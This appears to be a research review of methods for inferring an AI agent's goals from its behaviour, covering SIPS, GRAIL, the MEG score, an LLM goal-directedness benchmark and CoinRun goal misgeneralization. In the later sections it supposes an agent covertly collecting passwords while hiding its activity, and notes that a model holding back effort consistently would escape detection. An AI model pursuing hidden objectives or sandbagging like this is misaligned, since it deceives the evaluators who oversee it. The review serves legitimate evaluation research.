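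The measure depends partly on how often the model succeeds. Suppose a coding agent's fix passes a particular test with probability $p$, and the target is to pass every time. The total error is $1-p$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$, so the error-incoherence, which is the share of error that comes from variance, is $p$. An agent that passes the test 99% of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.99, whatever causes its rare failures. Success rate alone can't explain why long and short attempts differ on this measure when their average scores are the same. The failures in the longer attempts must also be spread more evenly across the tests. With two tests, the measure is 0 if one always fails and the other always passes, and 0.5 if each fails half the time.

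RobertM makes a related objection in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. A model with almost no error could still have high error-incoherence if its bias was even smaller than its variance, and that wouldn't show that it was incapable of pursuing a harmful goal. RobertM also argues that as models grew, their errors became more consistent or stayed about the same in most of the paper's experiments, so the abstract's emphasis on larger models being less coherent was selective. A commenter adds that the best strategy in some games is to act randomly, which the measure could wrongly count as incoherence.

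One of the paper's authors agreed in reply that "coherence" was a confusing name for consistency across samples and that some of the writing had overstated the implications. In a later summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and say their most robust finding is the effect of longer reasoning and action. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, still expects such measurements to predict the errors of far more capable systems better than thought experiments do.

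Even the correlation between longer attempts and less consistent results may not be caused by the models. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a short argument might plausibly support only one answer to a question, while longer arguments could support several. Longer attempts would then vary more whichever model produced them. Evaluators could still expect less repeatable results from long attempts, but the correlation wouldn't show that making an agent think less would make it more consistent.

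A recogniser that watches a single run also needs the steps within that run to be consistently directed at one goal, which this study didn't measure. An agent that picked a goal at random at the start of each run and went straight to it would have very inconsistent results, but a shortest-path model would fit every run. The same model would fit no run of an agent that always made the same pointless detour and then failed in the same way, even though its errors would be perfectly consistent. To tell these agents apart, an evaluator would have to repeat the task and compare the steps as well as the outcomes.

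## Can a recogniser allow for agents that plan badly or have habits?

Lowering β allows for random mistakes, but not for an agent that always takes the same detour or one that fails because it didn't think far enough ahead. Researchers have tried to handle such agents by modelling the limited planning that causes the mistakes, or by learning from examples how the agent behaves when it pursues each goal.

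### An agent that plans a few steps at a time

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent for which planning takes effort. The agent searches for a while, follows the partial plan it has found towards its goal, and searches again when the plan runs out or the world doesn't match it.

The search is a version of A*, a standard planning algorithm that explores one state at a time. A* ranks each state $s$ by

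$$f(s,G) = c(s) + h(s,G),$$

where $c(s)$ is the cost of reaching the state and $h(s,G)$ is a quick estimate, called a heuristic, of the remaining cost to the goal. Ordinary A* always explores the state with the lowest $f$ next. The model agent picks a state at random, with probability proportional to $e^{-f(s,G)/\tau}$, where τ sets how disorderly the search is. It also has a limited budget. In the main tests it stops once a coin that comes up "stop" 5% of the time has done so twice, which lets it explore 38 states on average. It then heads for the last state it explored.

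Those tests used a τ of 0.1, which makes a state that looks one step worse about 22,000 times less likely to be explored next. The search therefore explores states in almost the same order as ordinary A*, and most of the agent's mistakes come from stopping early and relying on a poor heuristic.

One test environment, called Doors, Keys & Gems, shows how this leads to failure. It is a maze with three coloured gems, some of them behind locked doors, and each key opens only one door. Suppose the agent wants a gem that lies behind two doors, and it has picked up one key but walked past two others. A distance heuristic ignores the doors, so a short search finds that opening the first door brings the agent closer to the gem. The agent uses its only key and gets stuck at the second door, a mistake that an agent planning the whole route would never make.

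### Keeping weighted guesses about the plan

The recogniser that goes with this agent is called Sequential Inverse Plan Search, or SIPS. It keeps a collection of guesses, each of which pairs a goal with a plan that the agent may be following. It works as follows:

1. SIPS draws the goals for its guesses from the prior.
2. At each new observation, it checks whether each guess's plan reaches the present moment. If a plan has run out, SIPS extends it with the same limited search that the agent is supposed to use.
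3. It multiplies each guess's weight by the probability of the new observation, given where the plan would have put the agent.
4. If a few guesses hold most of the weight, SIPS copies them and drops the light ones.
5. As an option, it then revises some guesses. It may switch a guess to a goal close to the agent's current position, or replan from around the time when the predicted path left the observed one.

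The probability of a goal is the share of the total weight held by guesses with that goal.

SIPS needs much less computation than a Boltzmann recogniser because it only extends short plans as the agent moves. A Boltzmann recogniser has to compute the value of every relevant state for every goal before it starts.

The model also changes which observations matter. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses randomly at every step, so each step gives a little evidence about its goal. The agent in SIPS is random when it plans but then follows its plan, so most of the evidence comes at the points where plans for different goals diverge. SIPS allows for small errors in the observed position, but a guess that is one square off from the agent's actual position has its weight divided by about 3,000. The probabilities SIPS gives therefore tend to change in jumps.

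### Backtracking and dead ends

In one test, the agent wants the blue gem but collects only one of the two keys it needs. It walks past the second key, opens a door, and later turns back. Until it turns back, its path looks like a route to the yellow gem, and SIPS rates yellow as the more likely goal. SIPS then switches to blue, because an agent that had wanted the blue gem all along would turn back once it noticed that it needed another key.

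Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this with a Boltzmann recogniser and with the plain exponential of the cost difference. Both were slower to switch. The Boltzmann recogniser treated the walk back as a run of random errors. The cost-difference formula counted all the wasted steps against the blue gem, so it took many more steps of evidence to outweigh them.

Dead ends make the difference larger. Once the agent has used up its key, no plan for the blue gem fits the observations. In one such case, the cost-difference formula finally gave all three gems the same probability, even though it had already ruled out the red one. In another, it settled on the yellow gem because only that one was still reachable. SIPS identified the blue gem in both cases. A recogniser of this kind could also, in principle, allow for an agent that sets out on an impossible task. It would not account for the illegal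 actions that language-model agents attempt, because it assumes an agent that considers only legal ones.

In a pilot study, participants (eight according to the main text, five according to the supplement) judged the agent's goal at intervals along ten paths, six of them wasteful or unsuccessful. Their average judgements correlated with SIPS at 0.89 and with the Boltzmann recogniser at 0.51.

The Boltzmann recogniser was not a strong baseline, though. Its agent got a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing before that, with a discount factor of 0.9, so nearby states had almost the same value. With the β of 5 used here, an agent ten steps from its goal would be only about 1.4 times as likely to step towards it as away from it. If each step instead gave a reward of −1, that ratio would be 7.4 even with a β of 1. Part of the gap may therefore come from the choice of reward and not from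 the recogniser's failure to model limited planning.

### Accuracy and speed

The larger tests used four environments. In Taxi, the agent carries a passenger to one of three places. Doors, Keys & Gems also has three goals, and Block Words, where the agent stacks lettered blocks, has five. Intrusion Detection has 20 goals, each a set of attacks on up to ten servers. It has about $10^{30}$ possible states.

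The results below are for wasteful paths. Each cell gives the share of problems in which the method ranked the true goal first after seeing three quarters of the path, followed by the average computing time per step. The "informed" Boltzmann recogniser computed values only for states that appear in the test paths, which is impossible in practice because it requires having the paths beforehand.

| Environment | SIPS | Boltzmann | Informed Boltzmann | Cost difference |
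|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 0.67 (2.3 s) | 0.92 (0.2 s) | 0.79 (0.2 s) | 1.00 (7.7 s) |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 0.70 (0.9 s) | 0.33 (133 s) | 0.75 (6.3 s) | 0.83 (3.1 s) |
| Block Words | 0.97 (4.4 s) | 0.53 (61 s) | 0.93 (2.1 s) | 1.00 (39 s) |
| Intrusion Detection | 0.80 (27 s) | 0.05 (1,040 s) | 1.00 (5.6 s) | 1.00 (330 s) |

SIPS easily beat the ordinary Boltzmann recogniser in every environment except Taxi, the only one small enough for the Boltzmann calculation to finish properly. In Doors, Keys & Gems and in Intrusion Detection, the Boltzmann recogniser did no better than guessing.

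The cost-difference formula ranked the true goal first more often than SIPS did in all four environments, even though the paths came from SIPS's own model of the agent, with the same settings. Exact inference with the right model would do at least as well on average as any other method, so SIPS probably fell short because of its approximations. These runs used only ten guesses per goal and left out the optional revision step, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found hard to tune.

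On Intrusion Detection, SIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.41, as one would expect if it was completely certain every time and wrong in one case out of five. This suggests that it sometimes ruled out the true goal for good, because without the revision step it cannot return to a goal that has lost all its guesses.

After a quarter of the path, SIPS gave the true goal at least as much probability as the cost-difference formula did in every environment, for example 0.52 against 0.36 in Block Words. It was also much faster when there were many goals, because the cost-difference formula has to find an optimal plan for each goal after every observation. The cost-difference formula fails at dead ends, but most of the environments have none. The case for SIPS therefore rests on its speed and its handling of failure, and these tests don't show that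 it is more accurate in general.

### When the model of planning is wrong

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested SIPS on agents that planned differently from how it assumed. When the agent explored only about 8 states per search and SIPS assumed 38, SIPS ranked the true goal first 53% of the time in Doors, Keys & Gems and 70% of the time in Block Words. With the correct setting, those figures would have been 73% and 80% for the same agents.

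Assuming the wrong heuristic reduced accuracy more than assuming the wrong budget. In Block Words, the agents normally used a detailed estimate of how many moves they still had to make. When SIPS assumed a cruder heuristic that only counts the goal's unmet conditions, its accuracy fell from 77% to 33%, where guessing would give 20%. Similarly, Chan and colleagues found that reward inference depended more on getting the type of bias right than its strength. The heuristic corresponds to the type of bias because it determines which mistakes the agent makes, and the size of the budget corresponds to the strength.

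SIPS was also tested on five people who played the games themselves. It recognised their goals correctly 79% of the time in Doors, Keys & Gems and 73% of the time in Block Words, close to its results on simulated agents. This is encouraging because nobody knew what heuristics these people were using, but the sample was small and the puzzles were simple.

### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds two sources of error to the SIPS agent, besides limited planning. With a small probability at each step, the agent takes a random action instead of the one it planned. It may also temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one, as when someone who wants to spell "pear" stacks the blocks as "paer" and corrects them later.

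The researchers asked whether people allow for the same mistakes. In the first experiment, 18 people watched 16 paths through the gem maze. The fullest version of the model correlated at 0.87 with their average judgements. In one path, the agent opened a door on the way to the red gem and left itself without enough keys for the next door. People recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, although they could see that it would fail. The model made the same inference, but a Boltzmann recogniser assigned less probability to the red gem and more to the yellow one, which the agent could reach without a key.

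In the second experiment, 27 people watched an agent stack blocks to spell one of five words. The correlation was 0.86. Once the agent had built "paer", people were confident that its goal was "pear". The Boltzmann recogniser gave more probability to words like "reap", which would take fewer moves to build from there.

This was a fairer test of Boltzmann models than the 2020 study, because each action cost 1 and Alanqary and colleagues fitted β to the human judgements. The best value was 2 for the blocks but 0.125 for the maze, the lowest value they tried. When β is 0.125, a move one step worse than the best is still 88% as likely, so the Boltzmann recogniser had to treat an agent that backtracks and fails as extremely careless to fit people's judgements of it. The fuller model had the same planning budget and rate of slips in both experiments, but its best value for search randomness also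 differed a lot between them.

The simpler models sometimes did as well or better. When the only errors in the maze were a few false steps, models that explained errors only as random actions fitted people's judgements slightly better than the full model. With the blocks, the Boltzmann recogniser also did well on paths with poor planning. The researchers suggest that those mistakes took only one or two actions to undo, so they looked much like slips. A detailed model of planning is therefore most useful when the agent follows a bad plan for a long time or can't undo it.

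People seem to have discounted many mistakes without being able to say what the mistakes were. When the researchers asked afterwards, participants noticed 81% of the mistakes in the maze and 70% of those with the blocks, but they correctly identified slips only 20% of the time.

These experiments measure agreement with human observers, and the researchers designed the mistakes to be understandable to people. An AI agent may fail in ways that people don't expect, and a recogniser that matches human judgements would then make the same errors people do.

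### Goals that nobody listed in advance

So far, the recogniser has had a short list of goals to choose from. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) provided no list. They told 100 people that an agent was using blocks to spell an English word of three to eight letters, and let them type in as many guesses as they liked. The number of possible words ranged from 145 to 807, depending on the blocks available.

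Their version of SIPS proposes new goals after each action by completing the letters the agent has stacked into likely words, using statistics on which letters tend to occur together. It then works out how well each word explains everything the agent has done so far, adds the new words to the old ones and keeps only a few. For example, if the agent puts I on top of N and K, the method may propose "pink". If the agent then puts T on top of P, completing the letters would still suggest "pink", but an agent spelling that word would have no reason to cover the P, so inverse planning gives "pink" a much lower probability.

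The researchers compared this with two simpler methods. One considered every possible word from the start, and the other only completed letters, without checking whether the agent's actions made sense for the word. They measured how much each method's probabilities overlapped with people's guesses, on a scale from 0 to 1. The combined method scored between 0.33 and 0.36, the method that considered every word scored 0.31, and letter completion scored between 0.30 and 0.32. The guesses of two random halves of the participants had an overlap of 0.44.

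These differences are small. The evidence is stronger in scenarios where an action made the obvious completions irrational. In those scenarios, both people and the combined method were considerably more accurate than letter completion alone, so people were evidently checking their guesses against the agent's actions. The combined method fitted people best when it kept only two guesses at a time, and it nearly matched the accuracy of the full list with far less computation.

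Keeping so few guesses makes the method slower to recover from misleading first moves. In one scenario, the early moves suggested "atom" and "custom" but were preparation for something else. People held on to those words after the evidence had made them unlikely, and so did the method with two guesses. With more guesses, the method recovered faster than people did.

The new method doesn't need a list of possible goals, but it does need statistics about what goals look like. It can propose only words it can build from those statistics, and the researchers found that ordinary English word frequencies were a poor guide to what people expected in a word game. Nobody has comparable statistics for the objectives of an AI system. A method like this might suggest objectives that people have already thought of, but we couldn't rely on it to propose a strange one.

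### Learning the agent's habits

A habit need not come from poor planning. Going through the park doesn't make the walker's trip to the grocery store any longer, so SIPS wouldn't predict it. Elhadad and colleagues' system, GRAIL, learns habits by training a separate policy for each candidate goal on recordings of the agent pursuing that goal. It trains these policies to imitate the agent, whereas GRAQL and DRACO train theirs on a reward.

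To recognise a goal, GRAIL compares the actions in a new path with those that each policy would have taken in the same states. The score is

$$\text{score}(G) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\lVert \pi_G(s_t) - a_t\rVert^2,$$

where $T$ is the number of observed actions $a_t$. The policy with the smallest average gap wins.

Suppose the walker has started north through the park on 95% of trips to the store and east on the rest, while trips to work have started east and south equally often. Today the walker sets off east. If each goal's policy gives a probability for each direction, and the observed direction counts as 1 and the others as 0, the squared gap is $0.95^2 + 0.95^2 \approx 1.8$ for the store and $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$ for work, so GRAIL picks work.

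The score isn't a probability, and it can give decisive evidence too little weight. Under Bayes' rule, one action that an agent would never take on the way to a goal rules the goal out. The score instead averages that action with all the others, so the action matters less on a longer path.

Elhadad and colleagues trained the policies with behaviour cloning, GAIL and AIRL. GAIL trains the policy to produce paths that a second network can't distinguish from the recordings, and AIRL does something similar but also learns a reward function. Both require running the policy in the environment during training, while behaviour cloning needs only the recordings.

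### How GRAIL performed

The first test was a version of the park example on a 9-by-9 grid. The agent started on the left, with one goal to the northeast and the other to the southeast. It always went north and then east to reach the first goal, and east and then south to reach the second. Given the first 20% to 40% of a path, all three versions of GRAIL identified every goal, for an F1 score of 1.00. GRAQL scored between 0.3 and 0.5.

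This confirms that GRAIL can use a habit, but the test was easy, since the agent's first move revealed its goal to anyone who knew the habit. GRAQL's score is also lower than the assumption of shortest paths can explain. Going north leads away from the southeastern goal, so a shortest-path recogniser should have identified the goal whenever the agent started north, even without knowing the habit. It would have had to guess only when the agent started east, so random guessing would give an accuracy of about 75%. GRAQL may have consistently broken ties in favour of the wrong goal, or it may have had too little training on the northern route, since its practice runs mostly went east first.

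For the second test, the researchers made the agent wasteful by inserting 180-degree turns before its moves, without changing its route. They recorded ten paths per goal, trained on seven and tested on three. The F1 scores, averaged over ten runs, include these:

| Goals | Share of path seen | GRAQL | GRAIL, behaviour cloning | GRAIL, GAIL | GRAIL, AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
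| 2 | 30% | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 30% | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

GRAIL's advantage grew with the number of goals. With two goals and 10% of the path observed, GRAQL was slightly ahead of behaviour cloning, but scores varied so much between runs that the difference means little. For six goals and 30% of the path, the full version of the paper gives 95% confidence intervals of 0.71 to 0.96 for behaviour cloning and 0.38 to 0.76 for GRAQL. These overlap slightly, but if the runs are independent, the gap of 0.27 is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

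A cost-based recogniser might have done well in this test too, because the extra turns cost the same whichever goal the agent has. Elhadad and colleagues compared GRAIL only with recognisers based on reinforcement learning, so the results don't show that a recogniser must learn from the agent to handle this kind of waste.

When the agent took shortest paths, behaviour cloning did worse than GRAQL in all nine combinations of goal count and visibility. With six goals and 30% of the path visible, for example, it scored 0.79 against GRAQL's 0.87. Behaviour cloning from seven recordings therefore gave worse results when the usual assumption of optimality was already correct. GAIL did better than GRAQL with six goals, but usually not with fewer.

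The researchers also used a simulated robot arm with four possible targets and gave the recognisers only the first 2% of each movement. They trained GRAIL on 150 recordings per target and added random noise to the arm's actions in some conditions. Behaviour cloning did best at every noise level. All three versions of GRAIL also beat DRACO when there was no noise. The arm's policy came from the reinforcement learning algorithm SAC, while DRACO trained its policies with PPO. Two policies that pursue the same reward well may still move the arm differently, and GRAIL had the advantage of training on recordings of the policy it had to recognise.

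On the grid, GRAIL's behaviour cloning needed about 5 seconds of training per goal, compared with roughly 300 for GRAQL. But the tests used only deviations that were constructed by hand or added as noise, and the test paths came from the same source as the training paths. Nobody has yet shown that GRAIL can learn the habits of a real person or a language-model agent, and those habits may change from one situation to the next.

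### Learning biases and rewards together

GRAIL copies the agent's behaviour without distinguishing the parts that reflect what the agent wants. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to separate what an agent wants from its biases. They used a neural network as the planner, so that it could learn whatever biases the agent had, and tried to infer a reward function from the same behaviour.

Many combinations of planner and reward fit any behaviour, so inferring both required an extra assumption. In one version, the true reward was known for some tasks, and the network learned how the agent plans from those before inferring rewards in others. In the other, the agent was assumed to be close to optimal, and the network was first trained to imitate an optimal planner.

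Learning the planner could give better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias. But a neural network only approximates a planner, and the loss from replacing an exact planner with one outweighed the benefit of learning. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for now, recognisers would need to combine some flexibility to learn from data with some built-in knowledge of how people err.

Later work has mostly avoided learning the planner from scratch. Alanqary and colleagues specified the kinds of mistakes by hand and fitted only a few numbers, such as how often the agent slips. They fitted these numbers to observers' judgements, so the numbers describe the mistakes people expect, which may not match those agents make. The AIRL version of GRAIL learns a reward function for each goal, but recognises goals using only the policy learned with it. In the grid tests, it scored below GAIL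 in every condition with extra turns or shortest paths, so learning a reward didn't help it recognise goals there.

### What each method needs to know about the agent

A model of limited planning can't explain why the agent leaves by the east door when its goal, B, is in the west. However short its search, an agent that wanted B and judged states by their distance from it would have no reason to start east. SIPS would therefore count the first step as evidence for goal A. GRAIL, trained on the agent's behaviour on earlier mornings, would recognise the habit at once.

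GRAIL has the opposite difficulty with failures that aren't in its recordings. If no recording shows the agent wasting its last key, the policy for the blue gem is learned without any example of what such an agent does next. SIPS can predict the mistake without recordings of that agent, as long as it has the right heuristic. It can also be used in a new maze once it is given a description of the maze, whereas Elhadad and colleagues haven't tested GRAIL in environments that differ from those in the recordings.

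Finding the right heuristic for a trained AI system would be hard. The Sokoban network extends its planned routes in straight lines more readily than around corners, which researchers learned by examining its internal connections. A designer guessing its heuristic from the rules of the game would probably have chosen distance. For an agent built on a language model, it isn't clear that any heuristic search would be a good description.

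GRAIL avoids that problem but needs labelled recordings of the same agent pursuing every candidate goal. Such recordings could plausibly be collected for a shopper with two regular destinations. But an evaluator checking whether an AI system has an objective that nobody gave it has no recordings labelled with that objective, and labelling them correctly would require already knowing what the evaluator is trying to find out.

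An evaluator could try to make the recordings by instructing a language-model agent to pursue each suspected objective. A policy trained on those runs might recognise the same objective when the agent pursues it without instructions, but only if the agent behaves similarly in both cases. An agent told to collect passwords has no reason to hide what it is doing, while one that collects them on its own account may work slowly and between other tasks. The evaluator would also need to have suspected the objective beforehand.

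Modelling the agent's planning requires less data, because the same planner applies to every goal. An evaluator could estimate an agent's planning budget and heuristic on ordinary tasks with known goals, then use those estimates to infer an unknown goal. This again assumes that the agent plans the same way for known and unknown goals, which the evaluator can check only for the known ones.

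## What can behaviour alone establish about an AI system's goal?

Goal recognisers usually assume that the agent is pursuing some goal and infer only which one. A trained AI system may have nothing that counts as a goal, or it may have one but lack the ability to reach it. Even a goal that explains its behaviour so far may not predict its later behaviour.

### How well does a goal explain the behaviour?

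*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), based on Dennett's intentional stance. MEG measures how much assuming that a system has a goal helps to predict what it does, compared with assuming that it acts at random.

The difficulty is that a goal predicts different behaviour from a competent agent and an incompetent one. MEG deals with this by considering every level of competence. For each average reward that some policy could earn, it finds the most random policy that earns it. That policy is the prediction for an agent with this goal and this degree of success, without any further assumptions about how the agent behaves. MEG then uses whichever level of competence predicts the real behaviour best. When the agent can see the whole state, the score is

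$$\text{MEG}_R(\pi) = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the system's real policy, $|A|$ is the number of available actions and $\pi_\beta$ is the maximum causal entropy policy for reward function $R$ with rationality parameter β. For a single decision, $\pi_\beta$ is the Boltzmann policy. Here β can take any value, including infinite and negative ones.

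MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the score with a mouse that starts in the middle of a grid, with cheese to its left or right at random. The reward is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, a Boltzmann policy with β = $\ln 2$ matches its behaviour, because $2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8$. This policy gives the mouse's moves an average log-probability of $0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 = -0.50$. Choosing each direction with equal probability would give $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable at infinite β and scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

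These scores measure evidence and add up over repeated trials. If the mouse reaches the cheese in eight trials out of ten, that record is about 6.9 times as probable under the best-fitting policy as under coin tossing. This is modest evidence, especially since we chose β to fit the record. For ten successes out of ten, the ratio would be 1,024.

MEG fits β to the behaviour, so the units of reward don't affect its score. Doubling the rewards, for example, halves the best-fitting β.

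A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is perfectly predictable when β is minus infinity. MacDermott and colleagues point this out, and say it fits the idea of measuring how unlikely the mouse's results are to be accidental. A high score therefore shows that the mouse's moves depend on where the cheese is, but not whether the mouse is seeking or avoiding it. Similarly, the score would not distinguish an AI system that always preserved a security log from one that always deleted it.

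MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a minus sign could mark any policy that earns less than random behaviour would. This gives the intuitive answer for the mouse, but it assumes that a system gets more of what it wants than it would by chance. This is a very mild example of the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be necessary.

### The choice of candidate goals

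An evaluator who doesn't know which reward function to test can search a class of them and report the highest score, but the result depends on the class. If the class includes rewards for the system's own actions, any policy that always acts the same way in the same state gets the maximum score, because some reward function in the class rewards exactly those actions. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would tell us little. If the class leaves out the system's actual goal, the score may be misleadingly low, so they treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, which needn't mean that the system has none.

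Searching for the reward function that best predicts an agent's behaviour can lead to the wrong goal, as one experiment shows. The agent had to reach a corner of a 4-by-10 grid without being blown off a cliff. The size of the goal ranged from one square to as many as four in each direction from the corner. The agent's policy was optimal each time, but its score for the true goal fell as the goal grew, because more policies did well at it. When the method searched for a reward function instead, the score stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a reward for those squares alone predicted its path better than the true reward did. Even optimal behaviour can therefore fit a narrower goal better than the real one. An observer would discover the mistake only if something blocked the nearest squares and the agent went to the others.

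MEG can't distinguish means from ends. Suppose an agent can affect whether it buys a house only through its bank balance. MacDermott and colleagues prove that such an agent must score at least as highly for some goal concerning the balance as for any goal concerning the house. An evaluator can therefore find evidence of a distant objective by looking at the steps towards it, but can't tell whether the agent wants money for its own sake.

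Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their examples concern goals the agent can't influence. In a maze without any cheese, wandering at random does as well as any other strategy, so maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) can't distinguish a mouse that is searching for cheese from one that is idling. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, they think that whether the mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how we model the situation. But MEG is zero in both cases, because when every policy earns the same reward, the most random one is the only prediction available. Zero is the right answer if it means that the behaviour contains no evidence about this goal.

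Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about the detail of goals is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, protein or an end to its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. All of these goals predict the same run through the maze, and we can always add another condition to make a new goal that fits equally well. They conclude that a score describes how well a modelling framework fits a system, not a property of the system.

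That conclusion seems right about the question "does this system have goals?", but it weakens MEG less than it appears to. Two people who agree on the reward function, the variables and the environment will calculate the same score, and MacDermott and colleagues already accept that the score depends on those choices. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves allow that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions prominently.

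Rajcic and Søgaard also describe two mice that can watch each other. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. MEG treats everything outside the agent as a fixed environment, and they argue that modelling what each mouse thinks about the other quickly becomes infeasible to compute. An evaluator who controls the other participants in a test can avoid this problem by fixing their behaviour in advance, but the result may not hold for participants who respond differently.

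### Lack of ability or lack of a goal?

Even when the mouse is alone, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) can't distinguish a poor sense of smell from a weaker pursuit of the cheese. A mouse that always wants the cheese but smells it correctly only 80% of the time scores 0.19, the same as a mouse with a perfect sense of smell that goes for the cheese only 80% of the time.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by asking how much of its ability a model uses. They define goal-directedness as

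$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{best performance with the model's abilities} - \text{random performance}}.$$

A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A score above 1 would mean the evaluator had underestimated those abilities. The benchmark is therefore the best this particular agent could do, rather than the perfect agent used in most goal recognition.

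To estimate that best performance, the researchers gave models a task made of parts and tested each part separately. In the simplest task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks without knowing how tall they were. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. The procedure went as follows:

1. The researchers asked the model to estimate the height of a single block, with nothing else to do, and recorded its errors over many runs.
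2. They simulated the tower task 10,000 times. In each simulation, they added errors drawn from that record to the blocks' true heights and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest.
3. They compared the simulated towers with the ones the model built when it had the whole task to do, and with towers made from two random blocks.

Suppose the blocks are 10, 8 and 6 centimetres tall. Random pairs average 16 centimetres, and the best pair reaches 18. If the model measures well enough to average 17.8 but its towers average 17.2, it scores $1.2/1.8$, or 0.67. If it measured only well enough to average 17.2 at best, the same towers would score 1.

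A second task gave the model the blocks' heights and asked for two towers as equal in height as possible. This required thinking of different arrangements, working out their heights and picking the best one. In a third task, the model also had to build the towers, while 20% of its actions were replaced by random ones and Wikipedia excerpts sometimes appeared as distractions. The last task combined building with measuring. All the tasks used three, four or five blocks.

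Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most fell short of full goal-directedness on some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the researchers couldn't be sure that either fell short. The clearest sign of unused ability was that every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them, so its towers were uneven.

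The goal-directedness scores differed from ordinary measures of performance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built a requested arrangement almost perfectly when that was all they had to do, but were no better than the other models when they also had to plan it, so they scored lower. No model was perfect at the combined task, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very highly because they did about as well as their separate planning and building abilities allowed.

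The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The researchers also measured persistence by knocking down a half-built tower and checking whether the model rebuilt it. The ranking was again similar, with some exceptions among the Gemini models. This is some evidence of a stable trait, although every test involved stacking or measuring blocks. Encouragement in the prompt improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's performance on the first task, but the model still did much worse than its abilities allowed.

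These models are now old, and the researchers couldn't test models trained for long reasoning because those often made up the environment's responses. We can infer little about current agents from these results, but the method is still useful.

Counting actions is a poor guide to effort. A model that measures five blocks once each takes 20 fewer actions than one that measures each block five times, so it would look more efficient while doing a worse job.

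### What the ability test takes for granted

A low score shows unused ability only if the model knows how to combine the parts. Otherwise, the model may have failed at planning. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, though on three of the tasks the models needed a hint that their first idea for an arrangement might not be the best. The researchers also found that the longer text of the full task didn't explain the drop in performance.

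Another assumption is that a short subtask needs less motivation than the whole task. The score compares one performance with another, so a model that made half an effort on both would look fully goal-directed. The models did try harder at measuring when it was their only task, so equal half-effort can't fully explain the results. But the method would not detect a model that held back consistently.

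A low score may also reflect a competing goal. Everitt and colleagues measured effort towards the goal in the prompt, but developers may also train models to keep their answers short and finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. A model that stops early may be strongly directed towards brevity, but its score on the tower task would show only that it is weakly directed towards building the tower.

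Rajcic and Søgaard accept that adjusting for ability could deal with some of their examples, such as a stone that can't move towards cheese. The stone's actual, random and best performance are all the same, so its score is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. That is a sensible result for something that can't show a goal through its behaviour. But their objection about detail still applies, because carefully building tall towers fits the goal of following instructions just as well as the goal of building tall towers.

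### The agent that ran past the coin

An observer can mistake a capable agent's goal even when the agent uses all its abilities. In the best-known demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained small neural networks to play CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin, worth 10 points, was the only reward, and it always lay at the far right. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles with skill but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

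During training, running to the coin and running to the right-hand end had been the same behaviour, so both goals had the same cost difference, Boltzmann likelihood and MEG score. Even with a perfect model of how the agent plans and observations from a million training levels, a recogniser could have distinguished the two goals only by its prior.

The agent might have been trying to move right, but it might also have been heading for the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to show that moving right was the better description. They also found that the part of the network that chose actions and the part that predicted reward had learned different substitutes for the coin, so speaking of the agent's goal at all may be a simplification.

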